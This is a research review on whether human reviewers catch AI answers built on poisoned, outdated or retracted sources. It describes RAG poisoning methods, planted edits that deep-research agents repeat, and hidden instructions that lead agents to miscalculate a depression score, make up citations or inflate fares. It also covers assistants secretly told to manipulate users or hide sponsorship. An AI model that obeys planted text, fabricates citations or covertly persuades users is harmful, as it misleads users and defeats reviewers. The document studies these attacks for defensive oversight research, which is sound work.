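# Can human reviewers detect AI answers grounded in subtly corrupted sources?

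## What is an answer grounded in a corrupted source, and what does catching one require?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model fetches documents and writes its answer from them, usually with citations. Search engines, research assistants and company chatbots use RAG. One example is Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. Google search has 2.5 billion monthly users, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026).

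The claims in a grounded answer are based on identified documents. Grounding helps keep the model from making things up, but if a source contains a false or misleading claim, the answer can repeat the claim faithfully, cite it correctly and still be wrong. Here, a reviewer is anyone who has to accept, correct or reject such an answer, whether a patient, a lawyer or a paid checker. The question is how often reviewers catch these errors.

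### From question to cited answer

A language model's training data doesn't include a hospital's private files or yesterday's news. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies such material when a user asks a question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. The system splits its documents into short passages, called chunks, and indexes them in advance. When a question comes in, a retriever selects the chunks that match it best, and a reranker may reorder them. The system then puts the selected chunks in the prompt with the question, and the model uses both to write its answer.

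*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes how a retriever matches texts to a question. Encoders turn the question Q and every text T in the collection into lists of numbers. The retriever then computes a similarity score, S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), f(T)), and keeps the handful of texts that score highest. The score does not depend on whether a text is true. A page with the wrong dose of a drug will score about the same as a page with the right dose, because both are equally about that drug.

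In newer "agentic" systems, the model itself chooses what to search for and when to stop. That gives it more chances to find a page that contradicts the false one. But in the systems Tang and colleagues examined, the agent could not change the collection it searched, so a false page stayed in the collection.

*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that write citations along with the answer from systems that add them to a finished draft. Anthropic's *Citations*, a documentation page for developers, describes one current product. The software splits each document into sentences, and the response pairs claims with the exact text they are based on and its location, such as a page number in a PDF. The sample request on that page includes a note to the model: "This is a trustworthy document." The developer writes that note, and no step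 in the process checks whether it is true.

### Two ways to get the same wrong dose

In an invented case, a table on a hospital's guideline page gives a drug's starting dose as 15 mg a day, with a maximum of 60 mg. The next row gives 45 mg for a different drug. A nurse asks the hospital's AI assistant for the first drug's starting dose and gets "45 mg a day", with a link to the page.

Suppose somebody has changed the 15 on the page to 45, and the assistant finds the right page, copies the figure accurately and cites the right row. The answer contains an inherited error, a mistake carried over from the source. If the page is intact but the assistant takes its number from the wrong row, the answer contains an introduced error, a mistake the assistant added. Hallucinations are also introduced errors.

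The nurse sees the same words whether the model misread the row or someone altered the page. She can do a citation check by clicking the link and comparing the answer with the page. If the model misread the row, she finds 15 on the page and 45 in the answer. If someone altered the page, she finds 45 in both places, so the answer passes the check and she has more reason to trust a triple dose than before she looked. To catch the altered page, she needs a source check, which means consulting a second reference, a pharmacist, or an older copy of the guideline.

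Citation checks can be well designed and still miss a corrupted source, because they test only whether the source supports the answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines this support formally. A statement s is attributable to a source P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the sentence "According to P, s". Rashkin and colleagues declined to judge whether s is true, and assumed that the source is a sound reference. In the nurse's case, "According to the guideline page, the starting dose is 45 mg" is correct for the altered page and incorrect for the intact one.

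The developers of GopherCite, a 2022 model trained to back its answers with verbatim quotes, warned that "not all claims supported by evidence are true", a line that *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) repeats. *DREAM* (Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls the mistake of assuming that a supported claim is true the "Citation-Alignment Fallacy", and demonstrates it with a small experiment. The researchers wrote 15 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a plausible false one, and gave both claims citations that supported them equally well. They then replaced more and more of the true claims with the false ones. A standard automated score based on citation checking stayed the same at every level of corruption, while a score based on searching for outside evidence fell steadily. The sample was small and the checkers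 were programs rather than people, but more pairs would not change the first result, because citation checking only tests whether a claim matches its source.

Citation checks are still useful because AI systems introduce many errors. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a set of open biomedical research questions for AI agents, includes an audit of 4,649 citations to real papers. Of the cited papers, 37.4% fully supported the claim attached to them, 46.7% partly supported it, and 15.9% were the wrong paper, though a second AI judge put the last share at 10.6%.

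How well sources support an answer is a very poor guide to whether the answer is true. Agnoli and colleagues studied Google's AI Overviews using 3,611 health questions. They estimate that the cited page supported 56.7% of cited statements. When they scored the same overviews against physicians' checklists of what a good answer should contain, accuracy had no relation to how well the cited pages supported the statements (a correlation of 0.01). However, an AI model did the scoring, and short questions did show a weak correlation of 0.06 for accuracy and completeness together.

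One possible reason is that a citation need not show where an answer came from. Tang and colleagues point out that the model may have already learned the answer in training, and the citation merely supplies a source for it. Showing that a passage caused an answer requires removing the passage, or replacing it with one that contradicts it, and seeing whether the answer changes. In the nurse's case, if the assistant had learned 15 mg in training and wrote that while citing the altered page, a citation check would flag a correct answer as wrong.

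Most experiments on reviewers have used answers that contradict a good source. They show how well people catch errors the AI introduced, but there is no reason to expect the same results for errors it inherited from a corrupted source.

### How a source comes to be wrong

Some corrupted sources are poisoned, meaning that someone planted or altered them to mislead an AI system or its users. Zou and colleagues note that an attacker could do this by editing a Wikipedia page, putting up a website or, for a company's private collection, being an insider. For the attack to work, the retriever must pick up the planted text for the target question, and the model must produce the attacker's answer after reading it. The text need not contain any instructions to the AI, since a false statement is enough if it meets both conditions.

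The same altered dose could be a pharmacist's typing error. It would look identical to the nurse, but because no attacker was involved, there would be no suspicious edit or strange web address to reveal the error.

Outdated sources were once correct. The guideline page, for example, may have been right to give 45 mg until the hospital lowered the dose last spring. Ben Avraham and colleagues had a model write reports on 20 fast-moving topics, such as the legal status of TikTok in the United States, once with current information and once as though it were still January 2025. An existing benchmark scored the two sets almost equally for comprehensiveness, at 50.02 and 50.04.

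Retracted sources are papers that a journal has formally withdrawn, for error or fraud, but that remain in circulation. Retraction changes a paper's status but not its text, and a copy in a database may carry no sign of it. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three models without web access the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles. Each model answered, in 82% to 88% of cases, that the article had not been retracted. This is why *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* does not count an accurate summary of a retracted paper as correct handling unless the tool also recognises and explains the retraction.

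Corrupted training data can produce the same wrong dose as a corrupted source, but it is a different problem because the falsehood is in the model's parameters. Zou and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons training data has to compromise the model itself, which is hard when a large company built it, while one who poisons a document collection leaves the model unchanged. Corrupted training data also leaves reviewers no document to inspect, whereas a corrupted source is a page they can check, with an author, a date and perhaps an edit history.

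Looking at the source is not much use if the falsehood is well hidden. The running example in *PoisonedRAG* is a text naming Tim Cook as chief executive of OpenAI, which can make a model answer wrongly but which many readers would recognize as false. Neither of the paper's two conditions for a successful attack requires the text to fool a person, so a poisoned page's success against an AI system does not show whether a reviewer would catch it.

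Yigit-Sert (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, aimed for something harder to spot. The instructions for generating false passages called for a confident, encyclopedia-like tone, no disclaimers, and a difference from the truth that was "subtle but meaningful". In the dose example, changing 15 mg to 45 mg is subtle for three reasons. It is plausible, since many drugs start at 45 mg. It is local, since only one character has changed, so a reader who checks any other fact on the page will find it correct and trust the page more. It is also consistent with its surroundings, because 45 is below the stated maximum of 60. If the 15 were changed to 95 instead, which is also a one-digit change, the starting dose would exceed the maximum printed beside it, and an attentive reader could catch the error without leaving the page. The change to 45 is harmful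 even though it is subtle, because the patient gets three times the correct dose.

### Open, notice, act

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, set out a general framework for human oversight in which the overseer gathers cues until there are enough to justify stepping in. The cues have to be available, and the overseer has to detect them and interpret them correctly. Stepping in also requires, among other things, authority, skill, willingness and a feasible way to do it in the time available.

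To catch an error in a cited answer, a reviewer must open the evidence, notice the error, and act on it. Errors inherited from the source are especially hard to notice because the answer matches the source, so reviewers don't see the mismatch that would normally alert them. They can notice the error only if it conflicts with their own knowledge or another document. Automation bias, the tendency to go along with automated advice despite contrary evidence, can weaken every step.

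In a hypothetical case, reviewers receive 100 answers with errors inherited from their sources. They open the source for 30, notice the error in 12 of those, and correct 9. The share of errors corrected is the product of the rates at each step (30% × 40% × 75% = 9%).

- Opened: 30 of 100, or 30%.
- Noticed, once opened: 12 of 30, or 40%.
- Corrected, once noticed: 9 of 12, or 75%.

Multiplying the three rates gives 9%, so 91 of the 100 wrong answers go through, even though none of the rates looks very low by itself. If the reviewers had opened every source and the other two rates had held, they would have corrected 30. That figure is probably too high, since people who open sources unprompted are likely to be more careful, and the rest might notice less. The calculation also leaves out reviewers who catch an error without opening the source, such as a pharmacist who spots the wrong dose.

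It does help in interpreting experiments, because the same reviewers could produce different figures depending on the study's design. A study that gives every participant the source skips the step of opening it and would report something like the 40%. A study of people working as they normally do would report 12%, or 9% if it counted only corrections.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that reviewers identify as wrong. In the example, reviewers identified 12 of 100 wrong answers, so the catch rate is 12%, even though three of the 12 were never corrected. Some researchers count only corrected errors, which would make it 9%.

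A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of correct answers that reviewers wrongly flag, because a reviewer who rejects everything scores 100% on catches. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, argues that scoring only the catches rewards suspicion, and proposes mixing in statements that are surprising but true. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), where the overseers are language models rather than people, illustrates its measures with a 99% catch rate and a 58% false-alarm rate.

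Overall accuracy, the share of all answers that the reviewer judged correctly, looks like a fair summary of both. It isn't, when errors are rare. Put the 100 wrong answers among 1,900 correct ones and compare three invented reviewers, the last with the rates from *Beyond Accuracy*:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught (of 100) | Correct answers flagged (of 1,900) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
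| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% |
| Catches 12%, with 2% false alarms | 12 | 38 | 93.7% |
| Catches 99%, with 58% false alarms | 99 | 1,102 | 44.9% |

The reviewer who does nothing ranks first, and the one who catches nearly every error ranks last. That last place is partly fair, because only about one in twelve of that reviewer's flags is correct, and colleagues would soon start ignoring them.

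Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, separates how well a reviewer can tell wrong answers from right ones from how readily the reviewer flags an answer, two things that accuracy combines. The first is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the catch rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. The second is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], which is positive for people who seldom flag and negative for people who flag a lot. For the reviewer with the 12% catch rate, d′ is about 0.9 and c about 1.6. For the reviewer with the 99% catch rate, d′ is about 2.1 and c about −1.3. The second reviewer is much better at telling wrong answers from right ones, but has by far the worst accuracy because they flag on far too little evidence.

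An overseer can catch a real error by luck, so *Beyond Accuracy* also records "right-reason hits", rejections in which the overseer names what was actually wrong. If a nurse rejects the 45 mg answer because the link looked odd, her rejection counts toward the catch rate, even though she would have rejected the correct 15 mg answer too.

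## How often do current AI systems repeat corrupted sources?

The answer depends on the test. In the summer of 2026, the leading chatbots rejected most of the false news stories that testers tried on them. In an election audit published that September, chatbots cited partisan websites posing as local news in nearly half of their answers. In laboratory tests, one bad page often turned a right answer into a wrong one. The number of errors from corrupted sources that reviewers face depends on how often a bad page reaches the model and on what the model does with it. Audits of finished products usually measure the two together.

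### False stories that fact-checkers had already debunked

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (NPR, 2026) describes an experiment by the US radio network NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard supplied 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, with a fact-check of each. The researchers wrote a neutral question about whether each story had happened and a leading one about why it had happened. For example, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the leading question was why Ukraine had bombed it. In mid-July the researchers put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. They also collected the AI summaries that Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo show above their search results.

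To count as a debunk, an answer had to open with an accurate reply or a challenge to the premise, analyse the premise or its sources accurately somewhere in the text, and reach the right conclusion. Answers that met only one or two of these criteria counted as "muddled". The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time on average. The search summaries debunked them less often, though still in a majority of cases, but Bing's summaries failed more often than they succeeded. Bing's result comes from fewer than 15 answers, because it showed a summary for under half of the questions.

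Some of the failures were partial. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the false claim to the respected French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. A pro-Russian network had circulated a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI did say that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph of its answer, where a reader who stopped early would have missed it.

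NPR also compared the AI answers with ordinary search results, this time counting only complete failures to challenge the story. A search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page repeated the falsehood. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the AI summaries failed more often.

This result doesn't necessarily show progress since NewsGuard's 2025 audit, which reported wrong answers 35% of the time, because the questions and scoring were different. The language of the questions can also change the result. In another audit, NewsGuard found that eight of 11 chatbots were much more likely to repeat falsehoods in Mandarin than in English.

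The stories in the NPR test were also relatively easy to check, because other people had already reported on them. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whose work NPR cites, found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. A hospital guideline with one altered digit is close to the worst case. No journalist or fact-checker has covered it, so a web search may find nothing that contradicts it. A success rate of three-quarters is probably too optimistic for errors like that.

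### Cited, but by whom?

On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in *Politico* of chatbots' election answers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they tested seven chatbots with prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, the only source named in the text was a partisan site. ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 17 of its 24 answers (70.8%), and Grok least often, in 7 of 24 (29.2%).

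The analysts counted citations and did not check whether the answers were true. A partisan site can report a candidate's voting record correctly, so the 48.2% figure measures how often readers lacked provenance (information about where a document comes from) that would have given them reason to be careful, not how often the answers were wrong. Voters can't tell from the names that the group American Independent Media is behind *The Alaska Independent*, or that the Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind *The Alaska Navigator*. Reporters at the *Juneau Independent*, an unrelated local paper, had to find that out. NewsGuard has a commercial interest here because it sells a browser extension that shows its reliability ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

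Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in that period, which suggests that volume helps a site get cited. Some publishers seem to be producing large volumes of text for this reason. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a site, ostensibly run by a US think tank, that published more than half a million words in nine days. Nick Cleveland-Stout, a researcher who investigated the site, traced it to an advertising firm that the Israeli government had paid nearly a million dollars through subcontracts.

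One person can have a similar effect. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes tests by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an AI-built voter guide controlled by one man, in 22% of its answers about the election, and Copilot cited it in 75%. Claude at first relied on established nonprofit guides but began linking to the Ballot Brief often in the second round of tests, so an audit can go out of date within weeks. Products also differ. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin that targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

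### Why audit results are not everyday error rates

Auditors choose questions that are likely to produce errors. This helps them find weaknesses, but their results are a poor measure of how often ordinary users get a wrong answer. Google objected to the NPR test on these grounds, calling the queries "rare".

Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot repeats the falsehood in 25% of answers to questions about planted stories, and that one in every 1,000 questions people ask is about such a story. Planted stories would then account for 250 wrong answers per million, or 0.025%. If one in 20 questions were about planted stories, the figure would be 12,500 per million. An audit estimates the 25% but not the share of questions that are about planted stories. It also leaves out every corrupted source the auditors didn't think of, so the everyday rate of inherited errors could be higher than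 this calculation suggests, as well as lower.

The wording of the questions matters too. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 about health treatments without giving it any documents. It agreed with the medical consensus 81.6% of the time when the question was neutral, but 66.7% when the question presupposed the wrong answer, for example by opening with "My doctor told me that" and a false claim. Half of the questions in the NPR test were leading ones. A test with only neutral questions might well have produced a higher success rate.

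The scoring method can make an even bigger difference. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of four chatbots with 3,136 prompts, found flaws in 90% of the answers about the US midterm elections. It counted an answer as flawed if it contained a factual error, a clear partisan lean or a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% contained factual errors, so more than half of the election answers were flawed only in other ways. The 36% includes both errors repeated from sources and errors the chatbots introduced.

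Companies also fix the failures that auditors report to them. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing summaries for them. Anyone who reran those queries would find an improvement, even if Bing were no better at handling new falsehoods.

### When a bad page reaches the model

Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers know exactly what the model read. Amirshahi and colleagues gave six models a health question together with a single document. The questions came from two public test collections, one on Covid-19 and one on general health, in which human assessors had already judged real web pages as helpful or harmful. The researchers added pages that a language model had written or altered to mislead. A second AI model then judged whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus. These are GPT-5's results for neutral questions:

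| Document supplied | Correct, general health | Correct, Covid-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% |
| Accurate web page | 98.7% | 94.8% |
| Real web page with wrong advice | 43.4% | 80.2% |
| Accurate page with its facts reversed | 37.1% | 82.9% |
| Page invented to support the wrong answer | 2.6% | 31.1% |

GPT-5 did much worse on general health with a wrong page than with no page. The third row comes closest to honest corruption, because people wrote those pages and may have believed them. The fourth row is most like the nurse's altered guideline, although reversing a page's claims is a cruder change than editing one digit.

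The models did far better on Covid-19. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers trained them more heavily against Covid misinformation than against false claims about, say, duct tape for warts. The NPR test fits this explanation, since its falsehoods were also prominent. Specialist reviewers would benefit less from such training, because their documents mostly concern things that nobody has argued about in public.

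These conditions are harsh because the model was given only one document, and the researchers assumed it would be retrieved. When they also supplied accurate pages, the models could perform much better. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, and newer models may repeat corrupted sources less often.

Retracted papers are another source of unintentional corruption, at least when the cause was a mistake and not fraud. The models Thelwall tested mostly failed to recognise famous retractions, but they had no web access and therefore no documents to cite, so their failure rate doesn't measure how often cited answers fail. It does suggest that a research assistant can't rely on the model's memory to identify retractions and needs to find the retraction notice, which may be missing from the copy it fetches.

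In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) measured how often a corrupted page reaches the model in deep-research agents, systems that run many web searches for one question and write a long report with citations. The Cornell Tech team noticed that these agents often return to the same few pages that anyone can edit or comment on, such as Reddit threads. They tested what would happen if someone added a short recommendation for a made-up product or business to one of those pages. To leave the real web unchanged, they edited only the copy that the agent received.

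In one example, the added sentence praised Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant in Austin that doesn't exist. The agent's report called it "highly recommended" and cited the Reddit thread. A reviewer who clicked the link would have found the recommendation there.

Across 176 questions on 11 topics, the rate at which reports mentioned the fake entity is the product of two others:

Pr(mention) = Pr(the agent receives the altered page) × Pr(mention, given that it does)

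Across the three systems, the agent received the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of those runs produced a report that mentioned the fake entity. For one of the systems, Co-STORM, these rates were 60.6% and 50.6%, so 30.7% of all its reports mentioned the fake entity. When the agent didn't receive the page, no report mentioned the entity. In a separate test with full Reddit threads, 30% to 53% of reports mentioned the fake entity when the agent had received the altered thread, even though the addition made up at most 4% of the text.

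The subject made a large difference. The agent included fake roadside-assistance companies in most reports when it saw them, but included fake cryptocurrencies in 30% at most. In another test, on 460 questions about medical supplements, altering one page led Co-STORM to recommend a nonexistent compound about 10% of the time. The researchers ran that test after moderators of a Reddit supplements forum had realised that real spammers were targeting it and had changed their own practices.

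All three systems ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the rates may overstate the risk in current products. It is also easier to get a system to repeat an invented restaurant than a wrong dose, since the model has learned nothing that contradicts the restaurant. The researchers did not attack commercial agents, because that would have meant planting falsehoods on the live web, so they could only count citations. Pages with user-generated content received 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% of those from OpenAI Deep Research. If the same pattern holds for the pages the two products read, OpenAI's is much less exposed to this problem.

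The design of a RAG system also affects how vulnerable it is. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, planted false passages in document collections and tested 432 configurations on 100 pairs of similar questions. The choice of language model had the largest effect on the final answer. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the planted answer about 17 percentage points more often than Meta's Llama 4 Scout and declined to answer less often. A retriever that follows links between related documents cut the rate of planted answers by about 14 points compared with one that matches keywords, and a retriever that compares meanings cut it by about 7.

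Retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by about 9 points. Adding an intact second copy of the collection reduced planted answers by about 4 points, but planting the falsehood in both copies increased them by about 6. Some of these effects may not apply to honest mistakes, because the planted passages repeated the wording of the question, which makes a keyword retriever more likely to select them. A pharmacist's typing error wouldn't have that advantage.

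### Faulty text that reads normally

Corrupted content often doesn't look bad to a reviewer who opens the source. Poison Fountain is a web service that some opponents of AI use against the crawlers that collect training data. Website operators forward a crawler's requests to it, and it returns newly generated text and code with deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, a study from the CISPA research centre in Germany, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked a sample of 322 of these documents by hand. Three researchers looked for false facts, broken logic, and functions that didn't exist or that the code misused. They found at least one defect in 219 documents, or 68.0%.

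One of the texts is a fluent report of a baseball game delayed by bad weather, with a stadium, an inning and a credit to the league's website. One of the teams is the "Fort Worth Astros", which doesn't exist. A baseball fan would spot that at once, but someone who doesn't follow the sport would have no reason to doubt it. Among the prose documents, broken logic (62.7%) was more common than invented facts (41.8%), and a reader can miss a bad inference even when every name is right. The code passed a standard set of filters for training data almost as often as ordinary code from GitHub did (93.6% against 95.0%).

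Poison Fountain documents target training data rather than retrieval, and the team found 14 of them in Common Crawl, a public web archive that developers use to build training sets. The audit is still useful here because it shows that such documents can read like ordinary documentation or news even though 68% of them had defects. That figure doesn't measure how many of the defective documents a reviewer would catch. The three researchers knew that the service existed to produce errors and had a list of the kinds to look for.

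## What happened when people were given answers from corrupted systems?

Most people missed the problem unless someone told them to look for one, and many missed it even then. Only a few experiments have given people a corrupted AI system and recorded what they did with its answers, and none tested errors the AI took from its sources separately from other kinds of corruption. The researchers usually gave the AI hidden instructions or a secret sales goal, or poisoned the model itself. These leave different clues from a false sentence on an otherwise normal page.

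### Poisoned sources and slanted summaries

Choi, Ali and colleagues (2026) presented the closest matching experiment, *The Illusion of Choice*, at a workshop in Seoul. People used a RAG system to make decisions in an artificial setting where the researchers knew the right answers. Some used a neutral system, and others used a manipulated one with poisoned sources and a system prompt (standing instructions that users don't normally see) instructing the model to reframe the evidence it retrieved. The researchers also had AI agents make the decisions on people's behalf, using neutral and manipulated systems.

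| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in decision accuracy | 50 points | 28 points |
| Corrected their first decision after new evidence | 40% | 93% |
| False-positive rate when judging manipulation | 30% | 48% |

For example, if people chose correctly 80% of the time with the neutral system, a 50-point fall would leave them at 30%. The average fall was presumably smaller, since 50 points is the maximum.

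Even after disclosure, only 60% of the people with the manipulated system recognised the manipulation. Judging by the false-positive rate, 30% of those with the neutral system also thought it was manipulated. These rates give a d′ of about 0.8, which means people were weak at telling the two systems apart. If one system in 20 were manipulated, then among 1,000 systems people would flag 30 manipulated ones and 285 neutral ones, so fewer than one in ten flagged systems would be manipulated.

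The 40% correction rate is relevant to source checks because they are a way of getting new evidence. These participants didn't have to find the new evidence themselves, and most still didn't correct their decision. A nurse who looks up the dose in a second reference might likewise stay with the first answer. The agents' 93% correction rate was much higher, but it would be less impressive if they gave up correct decisions just as readily when the new evidence was false.

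The experiment can't show how much of the damage came from the poisoned sources, because Choi and colleagues combined them with the reframing instructions. A citation check can expose reframing, but not a claim copied from a poisoned page. Separating the two effects would require two more groups, one with only poisoned sources and one with only reframing.

### Nine tasks with a compromised assistant

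In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems on a platform they call HAT-Lab. They recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In a session of about 40 minutes, each person did three of nine work tasks with an AI agent in a realistic workspace, which might contain an email inbox, PDFs or code files. The researchers had corrupted something in every task and told participants to concentrate on getting the work done.

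In one task, a coding assistant inherited an error from its source. Participants asked it how to add a software package, and it retrieved a developer guide that the researchers had planted in its document collection. The guide recommended a malicious package with a name similar to that of a legitimate one.

In most of the other tasks, the agent made errors because someone had tampered with its instructions. In the medical task, the agent wrote a report from a patient's answers to a standard depression questionnaire. Hidden text in the PDF made the agent miscalculate the score, so it described a patient who was not severely depressed as high-risk. Anyone who added up the answers by hand could have caught this. In the search task, a planted web page contained instructions for the agent to turn off its search tool and make up citations, which a reader could have discovered by opening the citations.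 In another task, someone had altered the description of a ride-booking tool so that the agent added $10 to a competitor's fare.

Every participant got one of three warnings:

| Warning | How it worked | Noticed something |
|---|---|---|
| Static notice | Appeared once, at the start | 8.6% |
| Persistent reminder | Appeared with every response from the agent | 20.0% |
| Interrupting alert | Stopped the work at suspicious output until the person acknowledged it | 25.0% |

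Every group received a warning, but the static notice may have been almost equivalent to no warning, since only 24% of the people who got it noticed it. Only 2.7% of people given the static notice correctly described the attack, compared with apparently 17.2% of those given the interrupting alert, although the paper labels these two figures inconsistently.

### What counted as noticing

Li and colleagues measured detection by asking participants, after the work was over, whether they had noticed "anything unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. They counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, so a person who found the cover letter a bit stiff could count as having detected an attack.

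Every task contained an attack, so there is no false-alarm rate to compare with the 8.6%. Some of HAT-Lab's participants would probably have reported something unusual even if the agent had been sound. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion, 150 of the 509 people in the control group (29.5%) reported seeing an AI label they were never shown.

The interrupting alert makes this harder to interpret, because some people may have answered "yes" in response to the alert itself, which warned of something suspicious. Even so, in three-quarters of the tasks with this alert, people said they had noticed nothing unusual in the output.

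The questionnaire may also have alerted participants to the attacks. In the paper's example form, the question about noticing comes before one that reveals the manipulation and asks how serious it is. If participants filled in the three forms one after another, they already knew about the first attack when they answered for the second and third tasks. That would raise the later figures.

The percentages match the paper's counts only if they are shares of completed tasks rather than of people, such as 47 of 549 tasks for the static notice. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something in at least one of their three tasks. The paper's description of the method gives group sizes of 101, 103 and 99, but its results give 183, 60 and 60, and the percentages match the second set. If the groups in the results are not the ones that random assignment produced, they may differ in more than their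 warnings. The improvement from 8.6% to 25% is large enough to take seriously, but it is less certain than it would be in a properly randomised comparison.

### Did expertise help?

In the planted-guide task, none of the IT professionals noticed anything, compared with 8.1% of the other participants. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox". They argue that experts judge the quality of the agent's output and assume its process is sound.

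However, the percentages correspond to about 0 of 22 professionals and 3 of 37 others. If three of the 59 people were picked at random, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance that none was a professional. In a second coding task, on assessing a job applicant's work, the rates were 9.1% for professionals and 13.5% for the others, which is probably two people and five people.

Over all the tasks, professionals, meaning people with advanced IT or coding skills, were slightly less likely than the others to notice the attacks with each warning (6.8% against 9.6%, 18.4% against 21.5%, and 22.2% against 26.5%). This is a reason to doubt that technical skill protects people from such attacks, but it is weak evidence that skill makes them worse at noticing. The experiment also doesn't show whether a pharmacist would notice a wrong dose.

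Participants who had little trust in the agent's work noticed a problem in 23.2% of tasks, compared with 7.0% for those with more trust. The paper treats low trust as a predictor of detection, but participants rated their trust after doing the tasks, so noticing a problem could have lowered it. Ratings from before the experiment are better evidence, and they show almost no difference by confidence in spotting AI errors. More confident participants noticed a problem in 8.0% of tasks, and less confident participants in 8.9%.

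Some participants described habits that would let through an error the AI took from its source. One person had checked only "the first few things" and trusted the rest once those matched. Another left the logic to the AI and looked for "simple syntax errors".

### When warnings made people more trusting

The interrupting alert helped much more in some tasks than in others. In the search task, 9.8% of people noticed something with the static notice, compared with 50% with the alert. In the cover-letter task, the rates were 6.3% and 40%. The differences were smaller in the travel task (7.9% and 15%) and the email task (9.3% and 15%). The alert groups had only about 20 people per task, so the 50% in the search task is about ten people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

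Li and colleagues think the alert worked where people could easily check the output. Someone looking for a strange spelling in a letter can see it, but an inflated taxi fare looks like any other fare. If they are right, an alert will probably do little to help reviewers catch an inherited error unless it also gives them a second source.

Participants considered the medical problem the most serious, rating it 4.33 out of 5, but noticed something in only 7.3% of the medical tasks. The paper calls this a gap between awareness and action. But in the example questionnaire, the severity question comes just after the manipulation is revealed, so the rating may show only that people thought the problem was serious once they knew about it.

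People who missed a problem often said afterwards that they trusted AI more, especially with the two stronger warnings. One participant said an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Among people who got the interrupting alert, those who noticed nothing rated the experience 4.59 out of 5 for pleasantness, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed something. Li and colleagues suggest that people see warnings as a sign of a well-run system. An alert might make a reviewer more confident in a wrong answer if they check the cited page and find that it matches the answer.

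A more specific warning may have the opposite effect. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people whose interface exposed a manipulative AI's tactics rated the AI's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 in the control group. These ratings measure trust, though, and people can distrust an AI in general without knowing which of its statements are false.

### Secretly sponsored books

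*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) distinguished noticing that something was wrong from identifying what it was. The researchers had 2,012 frequent readers choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search engine or an AI shopping assistant. They secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored". In one condition, they told the assistant to persuade people to choose those books, and in another they also told it to hide what it was doing.

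When ordinary search results placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. The share was 61.2% with the persuasive assistant and 40.7% with the secretive one. Only 22.3% of people with the persuasive assistant and 14.6% with the secretive one reported any bias. But those who did were usually right about which books the assistant had favoured, with an accuracy of 80.1% for the persuasive assistant and 68.0% for the secretive one.

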